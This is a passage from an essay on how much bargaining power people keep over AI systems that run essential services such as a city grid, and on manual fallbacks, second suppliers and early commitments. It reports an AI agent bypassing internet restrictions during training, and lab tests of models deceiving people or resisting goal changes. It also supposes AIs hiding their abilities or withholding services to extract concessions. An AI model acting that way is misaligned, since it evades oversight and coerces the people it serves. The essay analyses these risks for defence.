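Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore the losses it would suffer in a conflict. It would need to win quickly, with few losses, and to stop people from destroying their own resources, the way a retreating army burns its crops. They may be right, but the table shows that the terms people get can become very poor long before that point.

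### How the conditions stood in late 2026

AI systems in 2026 still relied on people to make chips, supply electricity and maintain data centres. Mohseni doesn't estimate θ for these systems, but an AI that can't keep its own computers running is far from full independence. Salib and Goldstein also classed that year's systems as weak enough for people to control reliably.

OpenAI provided a small test in September 2026. During a training run on the 20th, one of its AI agents got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tools let a model do things such as run programs or search the web, instead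 of only answering in text.

OpenAI evidently considered the pause bearable, but this is limited evidence about whether others could bear one. The company chose to pause, and the pause covered only its own most capable models. Press reports described it mainly as a pause in training, so customers may hardly have noticed. We can't infer from it what would happen if a hospital or an electricity grid suddenly lost a system that it used every minute.

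How much an interruption hurts depends on how quickly people can replace the AI. Someone who uses it to draft letters can write them by hand or switch to another company's model the same day. Software developers would probably find the loss harder, since some declined to join METR's experiment because they did not want to work without AI.

For a service such as electricity, people may have only minutes to switch to an alternative. A grid operator might have staff who could eventually run everything by hand, but this doesn't help much if they need a week to relearn how. A second supplier also helps less if it rents the same model or data centre as the first.

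Salib and Goldstein cite laboratory tests in which AI models sometimes deceived people or resisted changes to their goals. This behavior falls short of withholding a vital service to obtain concessions.

The five conditions therefore did not hold for AI in general in late 2026. People could switch off even the most advanced systems, several companies offered alternatives for common tasks, and the systems were too dependent on people for Mohseni's argument to apply. A particular organisation could still have been in a much weaker position, for example if it had dismissed the only staff who knew how to do the work.

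### Keeping refusal bearable

The most direct protection is to keep people able to run essential services without AI. If the city's engineers could limit the harm of a blackout to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, the highest budget that residents would accept would fall from 95 to 55. The city needs to test this ability regularly by taking the AI offline, running the grid by hand, and measuring how long staff take to restore each service, because a written plan isn't enough. These exercises cost money and may cause interruptions, but they reveal lost skills while there is still time to relearn them.

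A second supplier can do even more, as long as it can take over quickly and doesn't fail when the first one does. It should use a different model, run on different computers and have a different owner. It also needs enough spare capacity to serve the whole city, which means paying for equipment that will mostly stand idle. Like any outside option, a second supplier can improve the city's terms even if the city never uses it.

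Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are. A rule that stops development once an AI becomes too capable would give every capable AI a reason to hide its abilities, even one that cares about people but would rather not be stopped. Dependence may be easier to check than capability, since people can count the workers who maintain a data centre. Mohseni also recommends preserving people's ability to impose losses on AI systems, because that is the only leverage people have left once those systems can manage without them.

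Commitments are most useful if people obtain them early. Suppose people have a good bargain with an AI this year but expect it to become more independent and demand more next year. If they can still halt its development, they may halt it to protect what they have. Both sides might have gained from continuing on fair terms, but a promise from the AI to be fair isn't enough, because nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

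In Mohseni's numerical example of this problem, if the AI doesn't care about people at all, they halt development in 65 percent of the situations considered even though both sides could have gained from continuing. The share rises to 86 percent if the AI has an alignment of 0.8. A more caring AI gives people a better bargain at first, so they have more to lose by letting it become stronger. The problem disappears only when the AI's alignment is slightly above 0.995 or when it can make a binding commitment to next year's terms.

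Such a commitment has to keep working even if the AI gets better at finding ways around it. Its terms also reflect how much power each side had when they agreed to it. Before a city hands over its grid, it should therefore settle who keeps the access codes, who trains the operators and who may disconnect the system. If it waits until afterwards, it may have to accept whatever the AI proposes.
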